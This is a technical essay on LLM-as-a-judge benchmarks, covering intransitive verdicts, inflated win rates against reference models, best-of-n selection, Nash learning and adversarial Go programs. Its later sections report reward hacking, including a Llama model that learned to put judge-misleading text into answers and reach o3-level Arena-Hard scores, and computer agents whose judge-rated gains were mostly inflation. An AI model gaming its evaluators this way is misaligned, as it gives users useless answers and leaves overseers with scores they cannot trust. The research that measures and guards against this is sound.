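*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives two causes for violations of transitivity on single prompts. One is the judge's bias toward answers in a particular position. Suppose three answers are equally good and the judge always picks the one it reads first. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the verdicts form a cycle.

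The team split the prompts by whether GPT-4 Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. For the trio with the most similar models, there was one violation among the 217 prompts that passed this test and 67 among the other 588. The association is strong, but part of it may come from the answers themselves. When two answers are nearly equal, the verdict can change because of a small position bias or almost any other small influence.

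Judging every pair of responses in both orders, instead of choosing one order at random, cut GPT-4 Turbo's transitivity violations by 17% to 44%. The reduction was smallest when the models compared were most similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's violations rose slightly. The order of the responses affected its verdicts on more than 96% of prompts, so averaging the two orders left many near-ties.

The other proposed cause is that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness. The single violation among the 217 prompts is weak evidence for this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a later experiment, in which a judge wrote one set of criteria per question and applied it to every pair of answers. Disagreements between the two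 orders fell by 16.1%, and a broader measure of inconsistency fell by 11.0%. Changing criteria seem to explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

The AlpacaEval experiment also tested different instructions on its most similar trio, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge:

| Instructions | Prompts unaffected by position | Violations, near-even verdicts counted as ties | Violations without that rule |
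|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Choose directly, using a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Explain, then choose | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Explain, then choose, using a checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Explain, then choose, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Explain, then choose, using a checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist made almost no difference when the judge chose directly. Asking for an explanation reduced position bias but more than doubled the transitivity violations. The violations may have increased because an explanation makes each choice more certain. If the judge picks A with certainty in one order and B with certainty in the other, the average is an exact tie, and ties create violations.

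Fewer violations do not always mean a better judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity when judges explained their verdicts, even though those verdicts were more accurate. Models trained to reason give mixed results. Feng and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more consistent at higher reasoning settings. But in *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had more than twice as many violations as the ordinary version.

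### Newer judges

Later studies confirm that ties cause most violations, but the rates they report are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues tested judges on answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts, and measured how many sets of four answers contained at least one violation. The rate was 11.7% for GPT-4o and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. A set of four contains four trios, so if violations were independent, GPT-4o's rate would be about 3% per trio.

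Their standard method recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different winners, which discards how confident the judge was in each. If the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, A has the higher total, but the method still records a tie. Adding the probabilities from both orders cut GPT-4o's rate from 11.7% to 2.8% and raised its agreement with the human-checked verdicts from 78.7% to 81.5%.

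Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found cycles in 0.0% of trios, to the nearest tenth of a percent, with each of six recent small judges, including GPT-5.4 nano and mini. The judges compared student essays and school reading texts, not answers from competing models. In 3.6% to 29.3% of trios, A tied with B and B with C, but A did not tie with C. These violations were more common with judges that more often changed their verdict when the order of the texts was swapped (a correlation of 0.93). On the reading texts, Gemma 3 4B kept the same verdict after a swap for 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, but the two judges' rankings matched the human ranking about equally well.

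*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) still found cycles when four judges compared summaries of 30 documents for coherence. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. The share of documents is much higher partly because each had eight summaries, and therefore 56 trios. Even a 0.8% rate would produce a cycle in about 36% of documents if cycles occurred at random. Rankings designed to remove cycles did not consistently agree better with human rankings than plain win rates did.

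*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports higher cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It treats some trios as untestable because one answer beats both others, so the third comparison cannot create a cycle. If the reported rates exclude those trios, the rates across all trios would be much lower.

The 68% that *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports for Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval cannot be compared with the 4% to 8% for GPT-4 Turbo. The 68% is the share of answers that are part of a loop of preferences, where a tie can link answers in both directions. If a judge ranked five answers consistently but called the best and worst a tie, all five would count toward that share.

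Feng and colleagues show more clearly how similarity between answers affects judges' consistency. Thirteen judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing every pair in both orders, so each judge gave 30 verdicts per question. They then counted how many of the 30 would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the count was 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2 for GPT-5-Chat. When one model wrote all six answers, the counts rose to 4.1 and 6.7.

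Most of these changes are needed because the judge's verdict depends on the order of the two answers. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, and on the similar answers such pairs account for at least 3.75 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.1 changes and at least 6.5 of GPT-5-Chat's 6.7. The scores therefore mainly reflect unstable verdicts on the same pair, and only to a small extent cycles or other contradictions between pairs.

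### Are human preferences transitive?

Human preferences are not always transitive either, so a transitive judge would not necessarily match them. In the same study, 20 graduate students compared answers to a sample of the questions. Their verdicts needed 2.2 changes per question on the varied answers and 6.5 on the similar ones, almost the same as GPT-5-Chat's. But Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the figures include disagreement between people as well as individual inconsistency.

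Chatbot Arena's votes combine many people's preferences, so they can form cycles even if every voter is consistent. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model in one set of these votes, but the models as a whole did not fit a single order. Pairings with few votes could break such an order by chance.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The difference of 4.4 percentage points is equivalent to about 33 points on Arena's scale. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because with that many votes the direct win rate has a standard error of only about half a percentage point.

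Related models may differ less in style, leaving less to distract voters from differences in quality, so the better model wins more reliably. Whatever the cause, a benchmark with Llama 3 8B as its reference could overstate how good Llama 3 70B is compared with unrelated models. The votes make the "successor bias" suspected in *Language Model Council* more plausible, although they come from people and concern a different model family.

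### The conflict over similar models

A reference model is most informative when it is close in strength to the models being tested, but violations of transitivity are also most common then. In the AlpacaEval experiment, which covered all possible trios of models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences violated transitivity most often when the three models had similar scores.

Two trios in the first AlpacaEval table show the size of this trade-off. Both include Qwen1.5-72B and Claude 3 Sonnet. When the third model was GPT-4o, which is much stronger, 48 of the 805 prompts had a violation. When it was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is close to both in strength, 68 did. Judging by the all-pairs ratings, using the closer model as the reference would provide about a quarter more information per prompt. That probably outweighs the 20 additional prompts with violations, especially since most involve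 ties and their effects can partly cancel.

Brocai and Becker give another reason to tolerate inconsistency between similar items. Under Bradley–Terry, reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by the difference in strength between the two items. The change is 0.2 when one item should win 55% of the time and 2.9 when it should win 95%. In a ranking of items that vary widely in quality, mistakes between similar items therefore do less damage than mistakes between dissimilar ones.

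This is of little help to a developer who wants to know which of two similar models is better. Using more prompts will reduce random error, but it will not remove a consistent mismatch like the one between the two Llama models. If two test models are only two points apart, a mismatch of that size could decide which ranks higher, however informative the reference is. Comparing the two test models directly would avoid the problem.

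## When beating one reference makes a model better in general

Suppose a developer trains a model, and its win rate against the benchmark's reference rises from 50% to 65%. The model may have become better in general, or it may have learned something that helps only against that reference, with that judge or on those prompts. Inflation is any part of the gain that does not appear with other references, prompts or judges, including human judges.

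### Measuring the inflated part

A gain in percentage points depends on how strong the reference is, so it is better to compare gains in strength, measured as the change in the log-odds of winning. Going from 50% to 65% is a gain of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. Against a reference 2 units stronger than the starting model, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the same gain in strength would raise the win rate from 11.9% to 20.1%. That rise is only 8 points, but it would show no inflation. If the win rate rises only to 14%, the gain in strength is 0.18, and about 70% of the original gain is specific to the first reference.

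Luck can look like inflation. With 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A developer who saves 20 equally good versions of a model and reports the best score would gain about 4 points from luck alone if the errors were independent. The gain is smaller when the versions are tested on the same prompts, because they share some of their errors. Repeating the training run helps to distinguish luck from inflation, because the same tricks should raise the score again with the same reference, judge and prompts, while a lucky gain should not recur.

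A judging error causes inflation when training makes the model's answers benefit more from it, for instance by making them longer for a judge that favors length. If the judge instead overrates the model's strength by the same amount before and after training, both scores are too high but the gain is right.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out where a gain comes from, a developer can score the model before and after training under several conditions, changing one part of the benchmark each time.

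| What changes | What stays the same | Likely reasons if the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Judge, prompts | Training exploited weaknesses in the first reference's answers |
| Judge | Reference, prompts | Training exploited the first judge's preferences, or the new judge is noisier |
| Prompts | Reference, judge | The model improved only on some kinds of request, or it trained on the benchmark's prompts |
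| People replace the language-model judge | Reference, prompts | Language-model judges share a preference that people do not have |

Changing every part of the benchmark at once would show whether the gain is general, but not which part inflated it. Changing one part at a time can miss inflation if the replacement has the same weakness, as when two judges both favor long answers. Human evaluation comes last because it is slow and expensive, and people have biases too, such as the preference for longer answers among AlpacaEval's crowd-workers.

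The test also needs many prompts. With 500, the standard error of a gain in win rate is about 3.1 points if the errors before and after training are independent, and the standard error of the difference between two such gains is 4.4 points. Gaining 10 points against one reference and 5 against an equally strong one is therefore weak evidence of inflation.

### Why train for win rate at all?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is the only suitable way to evaluate a model when the data consist only of preferences between pairs of answers. They start from two conditions that any score should meet.

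Preference-consistency applies when there is one prompt, the model always gives answer y, and the reference always gives answer y₀. It requires the score to increase with the probability that the annotator prefers y to y₀. Prevalence-consistency requires every comparison to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, its score must be 0.7 times the first answer's score plus 0.3 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of reference answers.

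Only one kind of score meets both conditions:

score = average over x, y and y₀ of h( P(y preferred to y₀ on prompt x) )

Here h is any strictly increasing function. In the proof, preference-consistency means that each single comparison has score h(p), where p is the preference probability. Prevalence-consistency then makes a weighted average the only way to combine these scores. If h(p) = p, the result is the ordinary win rate.

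Many other measures fail, including a model's accuracy at ranking stored pairs of answers, which breaks prevalence-consistency because the model might never write either answer. Zhang and Ranganath also show that the training loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from stored pairs, can improve while the win rate falls.

The theorem doesn't specify which reference or which h to use, and it treats the recorded preferences as correct. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate deliberately breaks preference-consistency, since it can rank an answer below one that the judge likes less. Its developers believe that the judge overvalues length, but the preference data alone can't establish that.

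### When the same model is best against every reference

Zhang and Ranganath's second result gives a condition under which the choice of reference doesn't matter. Suppose preferences between individual answers to a prompt follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength for each answer instead of each model. The stronger an answer is, the more likely the judge is to prefer it, whatever the reference's answer. The strongest answer to a prompt is therefore the best one against every reference answer and any mixture of them. A model that always gives the strongest answer has the highest possible win rate against every reference, and is the best for every choice of h.

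Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the answer that does best against a reference generally depends on the reference. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then C does best against A, but A does best against B. Measured intransitivity mostly involves ties or small mismatches, so such clear conflicts are probably uncommon. As with rankings of whole models, the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't have to hold exactly for the same answer to do best against every reference, as long as the better of any two answers does better against every third.

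The result has other premises that matter more in practice. One is that strengths are finite, so no answer is certain to win. If the judge always picked the stronger answer, every answer better than the reference's would win 100% of the time. Training would then not favor the best of these answers, and a merely adequate answer would be optimal against a weak reference.

The judge must also be correct. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the strengths that fit them include a bonus for length. The same long-winded model would then have the highest win rate against every reference, so changing the reference would not reveal the inflation. Revealing it would require another judge or human annotators.

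Finally, the training must be able to reach the best possible model. Zhang and Ranganath found that it often fell well short. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models with various objectives. Even when they used the same judge for training and evaluation, win rates over the starting model ranged from 35% to 68% on one dataset.

### A higher score for the worse model

Among imperfect models, the one that beats the reference more often is not necessarily better. Suppose model X beats the reference on 80% of prompts and model Y beats it on 65%. The Bradley–Terry model, applied to whole models, predicts that X beats Y 68% of the time. Yet Y could beat X 60% of the time, even if the judge is always right.

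For example, let the reference's answers always deserve 5 out of ten, and let the judge always choose the better answer:

| Model | Quality of its answers | Average | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 on 80% of prompts, 3 on 20% | 5.4 | 80% |
| Y | 7 on 50%, 5.5 on 15%, 4 on 35% | 5.7 | 65% |

If the two models' good and bad answers fall on unrelated prompts, Y beats X whenever Y scores 7, which is half the time. In the other half, Y wins only when X scores 3, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, for a total of 60%. Training that turned Y into X would raise the benchmark score by 15 points but make the model worse.

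These preferences contain no cycle, since Y beats X and both beat the reference. A model that scored 7 on every prompt would beat all three, as the theorem implies. The problem arises when choosing between models that don't reach that score on every prompt.

The same thing can happen when preferences between answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three answers: a weak one (strength 0), a medium one (ln 2 = 0.69) and a strong one (ln 9 = 2.20). In this example, training cannot produce the strong answer without producing the weak one twice as often. The model can either always give the medium answer or give a mixture, one third strong and two thirds weak. The mixture has the higher average strength, 0.73, but loses to the medium answer 50.5% of the time.

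Their numbers also show how the best choice depends on the reference:

| Choice | Reference always gives the weak answer | Reference always gives the strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always medium | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| One third strong, two thirds weak | 63.3% | 23.3% |

A model does well against the weak reference by being reliable, because a medium-quality answer already wins most of the time. When the reference is strong, even a medium-quality answer usually loses, so the model does better by taking risks that occasionally produce an excellent answer.

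Real training creates a softer version of this constraint, because developers usually penalize a model for drifting too far from the starting model. If the goal is an ordinary win rate, the trade-off between that penalty and the preferences depends on the reference, even under the Bradley–Terry model. The trade-off doesn't depend on the reference if the goal is average strength, because the reference's strength then only subtracts a constant from every answer's score. Most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this goal and uses a separate reward model to give each answer a single score.

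### Keeping the best of 16 answers

A very high win rate against a reference does not require any new ability. Suppose we draw 16 answers to each prompt from the reference model, keep the one the judge scores highest, and compare it with one fresh answer from the same model. All 17 answers come from the same model, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh answer wins only if it has the highest score, so the selected answer's win rate is 16/17, or 94%.

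Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that choosing the best of n answers gives a win rate of at most n/(n + 1). The win rate equals this limit when there are no ties, but ties can lower it a lot. For example, if the judge only marks answers right or wrong and the model is right half the time, choosing from 16 answers gives a win rate of about 75%.

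A 94% win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(16), or about 480 points, on Arena's scale. Yet Beirami and colleagues' formula implies that the selection makes no answer more than 16 times as likely as before. If the judge is right, the chosen answers are better, but the 480-point lead may not hold against other opponents.

Suppose another model is far better than the first on half of the prompts and far worse on the other half. On each prompt, the models' average quality differs by four standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the quality of either model's answers to that prompt varies. Choosing the best of 16 answers from the first model raises its win rate only from 50% to about 51%, because even the best of 16 rarely wins on the prompts where the first model is worse. If the gap is two standard deviations, the win rate rises to about 71%.

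### What happens if the judge's scores are half noise

Now suppose the judge makes mistakes. Let each score be the sum of true quality and random error, both following bell curves, with half the variance from each. If the scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the true win rate follows in four steps:

1. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77, with a variance of about 0.30.
2. An answer with score s has an expected quality of s/2, and its actual quality varies around that with a variance of 0.25. The chosen answer's quality therefore averages 0.88, with a variance of 0.30/4 + 0.25, or about 0.32.
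3. A fresh answer's quality averages 0, with a variance of 0.5. The difference in quality between the two answers thus has a mean of 0.88 and a variance of 0.82, so its standard deviation is 0.91.
4. The chosen answer is truly better when this difference is above zero. The mean is 0.88/0.91 = 0.97 standard deviations above zero, which gives a probability of about 83%.

The judge's own scores still produce a win rate of 94%. The true lead is about 280 points, not 480, so roughly 200 points are inflation.

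Changing the judge would reveal the inflation but overstate it. If a second judge makes errors of the same size as the first judge's but unrelated to them, it prefers the chosen answers only about 74% of the time, because its own noise pulls the result below the true 83%. If the two judges share some of their errors, the second judge's figure is higher and can exceed 83%.

With errors like these, choosing from more answers always helps on average. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that 1% of the model's answers are bad but fool the judge into ranking them above all the others, and that it ranks the rest perfectly. The judge is then wrong on only about 2% of random pairs, but selection finds its mistakes:

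| Answers drawn | Win rate by the judge's scores | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 1% |

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study this problem in general. They measure the judge's error by how often it disagrees with the truth on random pairs of the model's own answers. If that rate is low and the number of draws is well chosen, keeping the top-scoring answer is close to the best any method can do. With too many draws, this method can fail, and they propose a variant that limits how far selection can favor unlikely answers. They extend the results to a separate reference model, as in AlpacaEval, if its answers are not too different from the model's own.

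### Many small wins and a few disasters

A model that is slightly better than the reference on 70% of prompts and badly wrong on the other 30% has the same 70% win rate as a model that is much better on 70% and almost as good on the rest. Training that uses only wins and losses therefore rewards both models equally.

Suppose the reference's answers always deserve 6 out of 10, while the test model's deserve 6.5 on 70% of prompts and 1 on the other 30%. The test model wins on 70% of prompts but averages only 4.85. If a weaker model whose answers always deserve 3 becomes the reference, the test model still wins on 70% of prompts, but the old reference wins on all of them. Changing the reference can therefore reveal a weakness that wasn't visible in the first comparison. But if the new reference's answers always deserved 0.5, both models would win on every prompt, and the win rates would not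 reveal the weakness.

The benchmarks' finer verdicts help to varying degrees. Under Arena-Hard's weights, where a heavy loss counts three times as much as a narrow win, the test model would score 70/(70 + 90), or 44%. On WildBench it would get a reward of +5, which still puts it slightly ahead of the reference. AlpacaEval 2 averages the judge's probabilities, so the result depends on how confident the judge is. If the judge gave the test model a 60% chance of winning on the good prompts and 2% on the bad ones, the model would score 43%, but if the judge were certain of every verdict, it would score 70%.

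Choosing a different h in Zhang and Ranganath's formula would not solve this. The input to h is the probability that one answer is better, so if the judge is equally sure about a small difference and a large one, h gives both the same value.

### Training against an opponent that also learns

If training exploits one reference's weaknesses, a natural remedy is to let the opponent improve too. Munos and colleagues replace "beat this reference" with a goal that covers every possible opponent:

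choose the model π that maximizes the lowest value, over all opponents π′, of P(π beats π′)

They call this Nash learning from human feedback, because two players who both follow such a strategy are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone. Either player could copy the other, so the best win rate anyone can guarantee is 50%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the solution is also known as a "von Neumann winner". The approach allows for cyclic preferences, unlike a reward model that gives each answer one score.

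If the only choices are X, Y and the reference from the earlier example, the solution is Y, because it beats both others. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of prompts, the solution is to answer like each of the three a third of the time, which guarantees 50% against any opponent. A model trained only to beat A would copy C, scoring 67% against A but 33% against B. Nash learning can therefore lower a model's score on a benchmark with a fixed reference.

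During training, the current model and an opponent answer the same prompt. A preference model estimates the probability that the current model's answer is better. Training then makes that answer more likely if the probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Munos and colleagues' main method, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model, so the opponent improves as training proceeds.

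The penalty ensures exactly one equilibrium, a result that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) restates. Munos and colleagues prove that their method approaches this equilibrium and is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) away after T steps, where τ is the strength of the penalty. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The proof assumes exact preferences and a separate adjustable probability for every possible answer, which no language model has.

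They also trained models to summarize texts and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, compare the results. These are four of them:

| How the model was trained | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the blend-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 99.0% | 40.2% |
| Against itself | 98.3% | 40.8% |
| Against a blend, with a weight of one eighth on the starting model | 98.2% | 50.0% |
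| Against the starting model only | 94.3% | 16.3% |

The last model won 94% of its matches against the starting model, which it had trained against, but lost to every other trained model. Those models beat the starting model even more often, so the losses don't show inflation from a fixed reference. The last model was not the best response to its own reference, probably because once it won most comparisons, the preference signal was nearly flat and the penalty outweighed any further gain.

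The first and third rows resemble the example with X and Y. The RLHF model scores 0.8 points higher against the starting model, but the blend-trained model beats the RLHF model about 60% of the time. The 0.8-point gap may be noise, since both scores are so close to 100%. Munos and colleagues warn against treating the table as a fair comparison of the methods, because RLHF used a different kind of model for its feedback and they did not tune each method separately.

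A learning opponent can prevent inflation that comes from the reference, but not inflation that comes from the judge or the prompts. If the preference model favors long answers, the equilibrium will favor them too.

### Go programs trained to beat one champion

A Go program can beat one very strong opponent without being strong itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to defeat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training their first program took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points.

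After the team blocked that trick, a second program found another. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, slowly surrounded the ring, and captured it. KataGo usually predicted a win until just before the capture. The program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate would put the program more than 600 Elo points above KataGo. But one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the program. When the team let the public play it online, it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games. The result is a cycle in which the program beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the program.

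Changing the reference exposed most of the inflation. Without further training, the program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even those win rates are far higher than a beginner should manage. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, and other players later used it against several more programs. A new reference can therefore share the weakness even if the win rate against it is low, because the exploit may need adapting.

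KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against one updated version. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated program, it won 47% of games at the setting where it had once won 97%.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger defenses. One network, from December 2023, had more than twice as much of this defensive training as the version tested earlier, but a new attacker still won 65% of games against it. According to FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board*, the attacker's win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much before each move. Another attacker won 91% of games at a lower search setting with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. A network from May 2024 lost 56% of games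 to a third attacker, even with the larger amount of search.

The team also alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another did not remove the weakness either.

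Training against an opponent that also learns can leave gaps, as training against a fixed one can. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Idealized versions of such training lead to a Nash equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but the real program still had large gaps. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way may leave many kinds of position unexplored.

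The comparison with benchmarks has limits. The rules of Go decide who wins, so the attackers could not gain by flattering a judge, but they could provoke KataGo into blunders and consult its network while choosing moves. A benchmark's reference model has usually written its answers in advance, so a test model cannot lure it into worse ones. The attackers also learned from scratch with no incentive to play Go well, while a language model starts with broad abilities that the drift penalty helps to preserve. A closer equivalent in a benchmark is exploiting a fixed flaw in the stored answers. In *Language Model Council*'s trial run, for example, GPT-4-0613's answers were well short of the word limit, so a model might have gained against them just by writing closer to the limit.

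## What happens when models are trained on a judge's verdicts

The programs that learned to beat KataGo had to win under the rules of Go, but a language model in training often has an easier target because its reward comes from a judge that makes mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the judge's scores without improving the answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how this develops. One of the study's models matched OpenAI's o3 on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark it had never trained on.

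### Small judges that imitate a larger one

The team used a strong model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for human preferences. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first because they had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

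The small judges then supplied the rewards for training Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on a separate set of about 117,000 prompts. Each model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. At this stage, gpt-oss-120b gave no rewards but periodically scored the models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. If the small judge's scores rose while gpt-oss-120b's fell, the model was exploiting the small judge's mistakes.

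This happened with the judges that didn't reason. Most models eventually earned the maximum score from the judge they trained on, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them rose at first and later collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak. With the largest judge, penalizing Llama for drifting from its starting point didn't prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths tested.

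Both sets of scores rose with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120b's scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted which judges would stay reliable in training. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on existing answers (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and what happened in training.

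| Small judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given grading criteria by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without gpt-oss-120b's examples | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitating very short reasoning | 79.9 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitating medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | better, but below the full-length judges |
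| 4B, imitating full-length reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, imitating full-length reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a much smaller one with lower agreement appeared to succeed. The agreement test used answers from ordinary models, which rarely write the kind of answers that training produces. Choosing the best of many answers can expose a judge's rare mistakes in the same way.

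### An 8-billion-parameter model level with o3

When the team read about 100 of the Llama model's answers, they found that it had learned to raise its scores by misleading the judge rather than by giving better answers. The answers were of little use to the person asking, but they contained text that made the judge rate them highly. The judge was already instructed to mark down answers written to manipulate it. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this behavior, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

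This suggests a less favorable explanation for the reasoning judges' apparent success. By learning to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, they may also have learned its errors, so that the small judge and the large one overrated the same answers. The other judges made more errors that gpt-oss-120b did not share, so answers that exploited those errors did not get high scores from it. The study doesn't test this explanation directly.

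The misleading answers also worked on Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The team tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with the 4B reasoning judge, which scored one answer at a time, and one trained with an 8B reasoning judge, which compared pairs of answers.

| Test model | Creative writing | Creative writing, no style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
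| o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single-answer judge | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 31.8% | 8.2% | 8.7% |

With style control, the pairwise-trained model scores within the margin of error of o3 on hard prompts. It leads Nemotron, a tuned version of a much larger Llama model, by 4.2 units of strength, or about 740 points on Arena's scale, which isn't believable as a difference in usefulness.

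Style control lowered the pairwise-trained model's score on hard prompts by 11 points, moving it from far ahead of o3 to just behind. But style control adjusts only for length and formatting, so it cannot remove an advantage that comes from the content of the text.

### Why a different reference would probably not have helped

Neither model had trained on anything specific to Arena-Hard. Their training prompts came from another collection, their rewards came from small Qwen3 judges, and the benchmark's reference models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, weren't used in training. The high scores therefore can't come from overfitting to a reference. They come from a weakness that GPT-4.1 shares with gpt-oss-120b and the small judges that imitate it.

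The inflation persisted even though the reference, the judge and the prompts all differed between training and testing. Replacing o3-mini with another reference would probably have changed little, because the text that misled GPT-4.1 was in the test model's own answers. The "null model" topped AlpacaEval's leaderboard in 2024 by giving the same unrelated answer to every prompt.

The result has limits. Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 as the Arena-Hard judge, so it is unclear how well the answers would have scored with Gemini 2.5, the other standard judge. The models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored much lower on the benchmark. The team also did no formal human evaluation, though anyone reading the answers would have quickly noticed the problem.

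### How much of a gain other judges confirm

When tasks have a checkable outcome, researchers can measure the inflated part of a gain directly. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this for agents that operate computer programs. During training, a language-model judge supplied the reward for each attempt, and a set of fixed rules separately checked whether the agent had completed the task.

With CUAJudge as the judge, the agents' pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to the judge but by only 5.1 according to the rules, so about five sixths of the gain was inflation. With the paper's own judge, the two gains were 13.7 and 9.5 points. With OS-Themis, they were 7.9 and 5.0, so the real improvement was about the same as with CUAJudge, although the apparent gain was much smaller.

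Win rates can depend on the judge in the same way. In the summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues, the model that trained against itself beat the RLHF model 74% of the time according to the preference model used to train it, but only 49% of the time according to PaLM 2. The drop doesn't measure inflation alone, because the 74% figure also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

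Better judges seem to limit the damage. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested 12 combinations of a judge and a model in training. The better the judge was at first at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less badly the model eventually fooled it (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The data were too sparse to establish whether a better judge also delays the start of hacking.

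Another safeguard is to check the gains with several judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same answers by the training judge's criteria, and uses their unanimous verdicts. Only the judges differ, so any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score comes from the judges. A panel can still miss a weakness that all its members share.

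### Rewarding a model for beating a reference answer

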